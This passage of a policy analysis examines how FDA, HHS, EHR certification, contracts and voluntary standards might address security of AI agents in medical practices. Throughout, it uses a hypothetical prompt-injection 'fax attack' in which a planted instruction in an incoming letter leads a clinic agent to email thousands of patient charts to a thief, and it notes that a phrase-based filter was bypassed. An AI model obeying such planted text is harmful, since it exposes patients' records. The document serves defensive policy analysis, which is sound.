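FDA addresses agents separately. Hall Render reports that some uses of agents, including care coordination, clinical documentation and patient outreach, may fall outside FDA's authority, while an agent that controls another medical device or takes clinically significant action may fall within it. For such agents, FDA asks how autonomy, the use of outside tools, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the standard a product must meet.

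FDA's questions about tools and chains of actions are relevant to the fax attack, in which each tool call looks ordinary and the harm comes from the sequence. But as the law firms describe them, the questions are about agents that make mistakes, not people who deliberately make agents fail. FDA doesn't list cybersecurity among the paper's topics, and neither Covington's summary nor Hall Render's mentions a question about it.

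The same difference affects FDA's main idea for testing, a "competency-based" evaluation modelled on how doctors qualify. A company would first test its finished product on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and then confirm the results with real or realistic cases. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one method, "shadow deployment", in which the product works on live cases without affecting anyone's care.

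A clinic agent in shadow deployment might handle 10,000 genuine letters well, but if none contained a planted instruction, the trial would provide no evidence of how the agent responds to attacks. FDA could correct this by requiring the benchmark to include some letters with planted instructions, since the paper already lists "safety behavior" among the things a benchmark might measure.

### Where the clinic agent would fall

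FDA hasn't published criteria for placing a product on the scales, so the placements below are rough. The last column assumes the vendor's original design, which uses one login for everything.

| Job | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong output | Charts the login opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a chart before a visit | Non-directive | Limited to moderate, if the clinician can check the chart | 12,000 |
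| Propose a drug or dose | Action-directing | Possibly severe | 12,000 |
| Queue a renewal for signature | Action-taking with supervision | Possibly severe | 12,000 |
| Send a renewal unsigned | Fully autonomous | Possibly severe | 12,000 |
| Email a referral | Fully autonomous | Usually limited, such as a delay | 12,000 |
| Book an appointment | Fully autonomous | Usually limited | 12,000 |

The summary job scores low on both scales, yet instructions planted in a letter could make the agent use its login to collect every chart in the practice. The referral job scores high on independence, which might lead a reviewer to look more closely at the email tool. But referral is also care coordination, which FDA may not regulate at all.

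A more basic problem is that the scale for harm measures what happens when somebody relies on an incorrect output. In a theft, nobody relies on an output, and the charts emailed to the thief can be accurate.

A further measure could combine the three conditions for theft that Willison described: how many records the agent can open, who can send it text, and where it can send data. Suppose one agent obeys 1% of hostile letters and can open 12,000 charts, while another obeys 50% but can open only one chart per letter. If a successful attack takes every chart the agent can open, the first agent loses an average of 120 charts per hostile letter. The second loses an average of half a chart, 240 times less, even though it is much easier to fool.

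FDA has a fair reason for leaving out an access measure, since it generally doesn't treat the loss of records as a harm to health and HIPAA covers that loss. The measure would still be useful for safety, because an agent that can open every chart may also be able to change many of them. FDA already asks manufacturers how their products resist attacks on many patients at once.

### More monitoring in exchange for less certainty

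FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before sale if the company monitored it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for a decline in performance. According to Hall Render, FDA also asks about using supervisory AI agents, which would themselves need testing.

This exchange could be reasonable for clinical errors, because a sample would show if a tool's advice got slightly worse each month. A sample would probably not reveal the fax attack, because the agent still completes its normal work and a clinician who reviews 50 renewals would see nothing unusual. A monitoring plan for an agent would have to include its tool calls and outgoing mail. The vendor would also have to test the limits on the agent's tools before sale, since a theft of 12,000 charts can't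 be reversed after monitoring finds it.

Lenz doubts FDA would go through with the exchange. The agency's guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in Lenz's experience the device centre has been reluctant to accept such data.

FDA also seeks advice on models that device makers rent from other companies. Under one idea, a model company could voluntarily give FDA a confidential "master file" about its model, and device makers could refer to it in their own submissions with the company's permission. In MedTech Dive, a trade publication, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compares this to the drug industry, where the maker of a gel capsule can show FDA a formula that it keeps secret from the drug company.

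According to Hall Render, a file might contain the model's known failures, its safeguards, commitments about updates and the availability of audit logs. It could also include the results of prompt injection tests. The clinic agent's vendor could then submit an application for a device built on a model it has never been able to inspect. The file would not help the practice, which couldn't read it, and a model company with poor results might choose not to submit one.

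### Which products would the new approach reach?

A spokesperson for HHS told MedTech Dive that FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that is "generative AI-enabled". This seems to conflict with the clearance of UpDoc, the insulin app that uses a language model for conversation. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a device counts as generative AI-enabled only if generative methods are integral to its output or functionality. UpDoc may fall outside this definition because a fixed algorithm calculates its doses.

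If FDA reads the definition that way, the clinic agent's vendor could avoid the new approach by letting ordinary software choose the dose. That would make the dose safer, but the language model would still read the faxes and write the emails.

Some generative products already reach patients without premarket review. MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot called TEMPO, whose participants collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Section 524B's duties apply when a company makes a premarket filing, so a company in the pilot probably wouldn't have to meet them for its product until it filed.

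### What the commenters want

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from the professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments, which gave widely varying advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model companies and health systems, supports using the two scales to decide how much evidence a product needs. It opposes using them to decide a product's legal class, which Congress has already provided for. The Chamber also warns that a grid with sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around them instead of reducing risk. The clinic agent's vendor could do this by adding a signature to every renewal, which would move the agent down one level and leave the login unchanged.

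The Chamber asks FDA for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could currently describe similar products differently. It also proposes replacing general "competency" with tests of specific tasks. Task-specific tests would suit security testing, which requires a defined action that the agent must never take.

In response to an earlier FDA request for comments, the device makers' trade body AdvaMed opposed universal requirements for monitoring AI devices after sale, Healthcare Dive reports. It preferred to rely on the existing quality regulation and argued that duplicate rules could harm both safety and innovation. The Paragon Health Institute, a policy group, likewise proposes monitoring that concentrates on selected risks and uses existing safety processes. Existing processes would work well for adverse events that clinicians notice, but they have no obvious way to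 detect a theft of patient records that leaves no visible signs.

Doctors and hospitals are more concerned with who is responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that supports responsible innovation.

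The providers' argument is strong for prompt injection. If 500 practices each spent two days testing the clinic agent against hostile letters, they would use 1,000 working days, about four years of one person's time, on a job the vendor could do once. But the practice still controls some things a vendor can't, such as who may add an address to the list of recipients.

Patient advocates want FDA to look beyond devices. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots and AI companions need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring and said that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, said in the same article that most generative AI companies are staying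 with administrative tools until FDA clarifies its requirements. If she is right, uncertainty about device rules is pushing companies toward agents that those rules' security protections don't cover.

### Does FDA have the power to do this?

FDA leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation. Lenz thinks those for design and premarket testing fit existing processes, while those for monitoring may need new powers. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some lawyers also question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and expect confusion among regulators. States license doctors, so a federal agency that certified software as competent to practise would take on a role that belongs to state boards. This kind of objection would be weaker against security requirements, because Congress has expressly given FDA the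 power to set them for cyber devices.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, proposed in JAMA Health Forum that Congress create a separate regime for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. These systems would be regulated, but not as commercial devices. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes the proposal and reports that three experts RAPS interviewed supported it.

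Such a regime could include security duties for hospitals that build their own agents, which Section 524B doesn't cover if they file nothing with FDA. Its effect on security would depend on what Congress wrote into it. It wouldn't affect the clinic agent, which a company sells to small practices, and it could give patients different protection depending on who wrote the software. Large centres have engineers who could build and test limits on an agent, which is a reason to allow them a different process.

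These changes are unlikely to happen quickly. Covington points out that FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual authorisations, accepting change control plans from 2020, before Congress had authorised them. Similarly, the first agent that FDA clears with a serious threat model for planted text might set the standard before any guidance does.

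### Other ways to close the gap

The table compares changes that don't depend on the discussion paper. The costs are judgments, because they depend largely on what vendors charge.

| Change | Who could adopt it | Effect on the fax attack | Cost to a small or rural practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance that names prompt injection | FDA | Vendors of devices test whether planted text can steer the agent | Little, since the vendor does the testing |
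| HIPAA guidance that names it | Office for Civil Rights | The practice finds the route from fax line to email before an attacker does | Some hours of staff or consultant time |
| One-patient access for agents | HHS health IT office, through EHR certification | The EHR refuses requests for other patients' charts | An EHR update, and staff time for letters that software can't match |
| Separate identity for each agent | Office for Civil Rights, EHR companies or the practice | None while it happens, but staff can trace it and cut the agent off | Low for an extra account, higher for a managed identity product |
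| Mandatory incident reports | Congress, or agencies within their present powers | The same letter is less likely to work at the next practice | Staff time, unless the vendor reports |
| Purchasing terms | Hospital systems, buying groups, public hospitals | The vendor blocks email to unlisted addresses, if the contract requires it | Very little if the vendor sells everyone the same product |
| Voluntary standards | CHAI, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, NIST | Depends on who follows them | Free to read, but costly to apply without technical staff |

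### Naming the attack

FDA could act soonest by adding prompt injection to the list of threats in its 2025 draft guidance, which it plans to finalise as a priority this fiscal year. Manufacturers would then have to address prompt injection in practice, even though the guidance wouldn't be legally binding.

Vendors can easily treat a named threat as a formality. A vendor might test the agent only against known attack phrases, but most attacks got past Kearns's filter, which relied partly on a list of such phrases. FDA could avoid this by recommending tests in which a script replaces the model and requests forbidden actions.

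Guidance from the Office for Civil Rights would apply more widely, because HIPAA covers the scheduling version too. The office could explain that a risk analysis should treat incoming documents as possible attacks on any agent that reads them. It could do this before the delayed revision of the Security Rule is finished. Small practices might reasonably object that they can't evaluate a language model, so the guidance would have to give them a few questions to ask the vendor, such as how many charts the agent can open after reading one letter.

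### Limits and identities in the EHR

Certification could make the EHR enforce the limit on charts. A new criterion could require certified EHRs to offer agents a short-lived token for one patient instead of system scopes that cover the whole practice. The EHR would issue the token after ordinary software had matched the incoming letter to a chart. If a planted letter led the agent to request a second chart, the EHR would refuse. This would protect the practice even if the agent's vendor had built no limits of its own.

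Politically, a new criterion would conflict with HHS's plan to trim the certification programme. It also faces technical objections, because agents that click through the EHR's screens don't use these tokens, and some legitimate jobs, such as finding everyone overdue for a kidney test, need many charts. If the rule exempted those jobs, many vendors would probably claim the exemption.

The criterion would also have to cover the EHR companies' own agents. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* argues that researchers and AI companies can face more scrutiny than EHR vendors for models that do the same thing. A rule that limited only outside agents would worsen that problem and leave the built-in agents vulnerable.

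Separate identities are easier to adopt because HHS could simply clarify that the Security Rule's requirement of a unique identifier for each user applies to agents. In the example, the clinic agent has its own login and the attack still works. A separate identity lets staff trace a theft to the agent and suspend the agent without locking out a nurse, but it prevents the theft only if the account's permissions are narrow.

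### Reporting attacks

Mandatory reports would help show how often these attacks happen, and whether no theft has been confirmed because attackers haven't tried or because nobody has noticed.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to require important industries to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The agency's 2024 proposal included hospitals with at least 100 beds, so a practice with 12,000 patients would probably be too small. The vendor is a better source because it can see attacks on all 500 of its customers and could report the letters its software blocked as well as those that succeeded. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires makers of digital products to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

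Reporting rules can discourage vendors from searching their logs for thefts, because finding one may expose them to penalties and lawsuits, and they have nothing to report if they never search. Congress could protect vendors from having their reports used against them, but it would also need to require vendors to keep logs and review them regularly. In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, researchers recommend that health systems set up their own processes for reporting adverse events and check AI tools on their own patients.

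### Contracts and voluntary standards

A large buyer can demand limits on an agent without waiting for a regulator. NHS England already does something similar through its assessment form, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, could too. In 2022, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the government on security, published model contract terms for medical devices. Similar terms for agents could cover how many charts an agent may open for each letter, who may receive the information it sends, what it must log, and notice before a change of model.

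A contract protects a buyer only as far as the buyer can check that the vendor is following it. UC San Diego, which runs a large academic health system, told the White House that health systems lack the expertise and resources to stop AI harms from reaching patients. A rural practice has less of both, so it would benefit mainly when a vendor built the limits for a larger customer and kept them in the standard product.

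Industry standards could give those buyers a shared test. In August, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that writes standards for health AI, formed a cybersecurity work group of nearly 100 health system, insurer and industry leaders. The group plans to publish a risk assessment tool and playbooks by the end of 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*). It formed because powerful new models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, had changed the threats that hospitals face. That concern is mostly about attackers who use AI, so the playbooks might give little space to how a hospital's own agent could be tricked.

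NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes indirect prompt injection attacks in its 2024 profile for generative AI, a voluntary companion to its AI risk framework. But the profile is for every industry, and a clinic would need help to turn it into settings for an agent.

Careless organisations can ignore voluntary standards, but US health law gives them some reason to follow them. Since 2021, when HHS decides on penalties under the Security Rule, it has had to consider whether an organisation followed recognised security practices, including NIST's, for the previous 12 months. If HHS accepted a standard for agents as a recognised practice, a clinic that adopted it could expect more lenient treatment after a breach, though this incentive is weak while penalties are rare.

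States are also trying sandboxes, programmes in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, considers the lack of proof that health AI works a bigger obstacle than policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). A state could use a sandbox to send malicious faxes to agents that hold fictional patient charts, and publish how many charts the agents disclosed.
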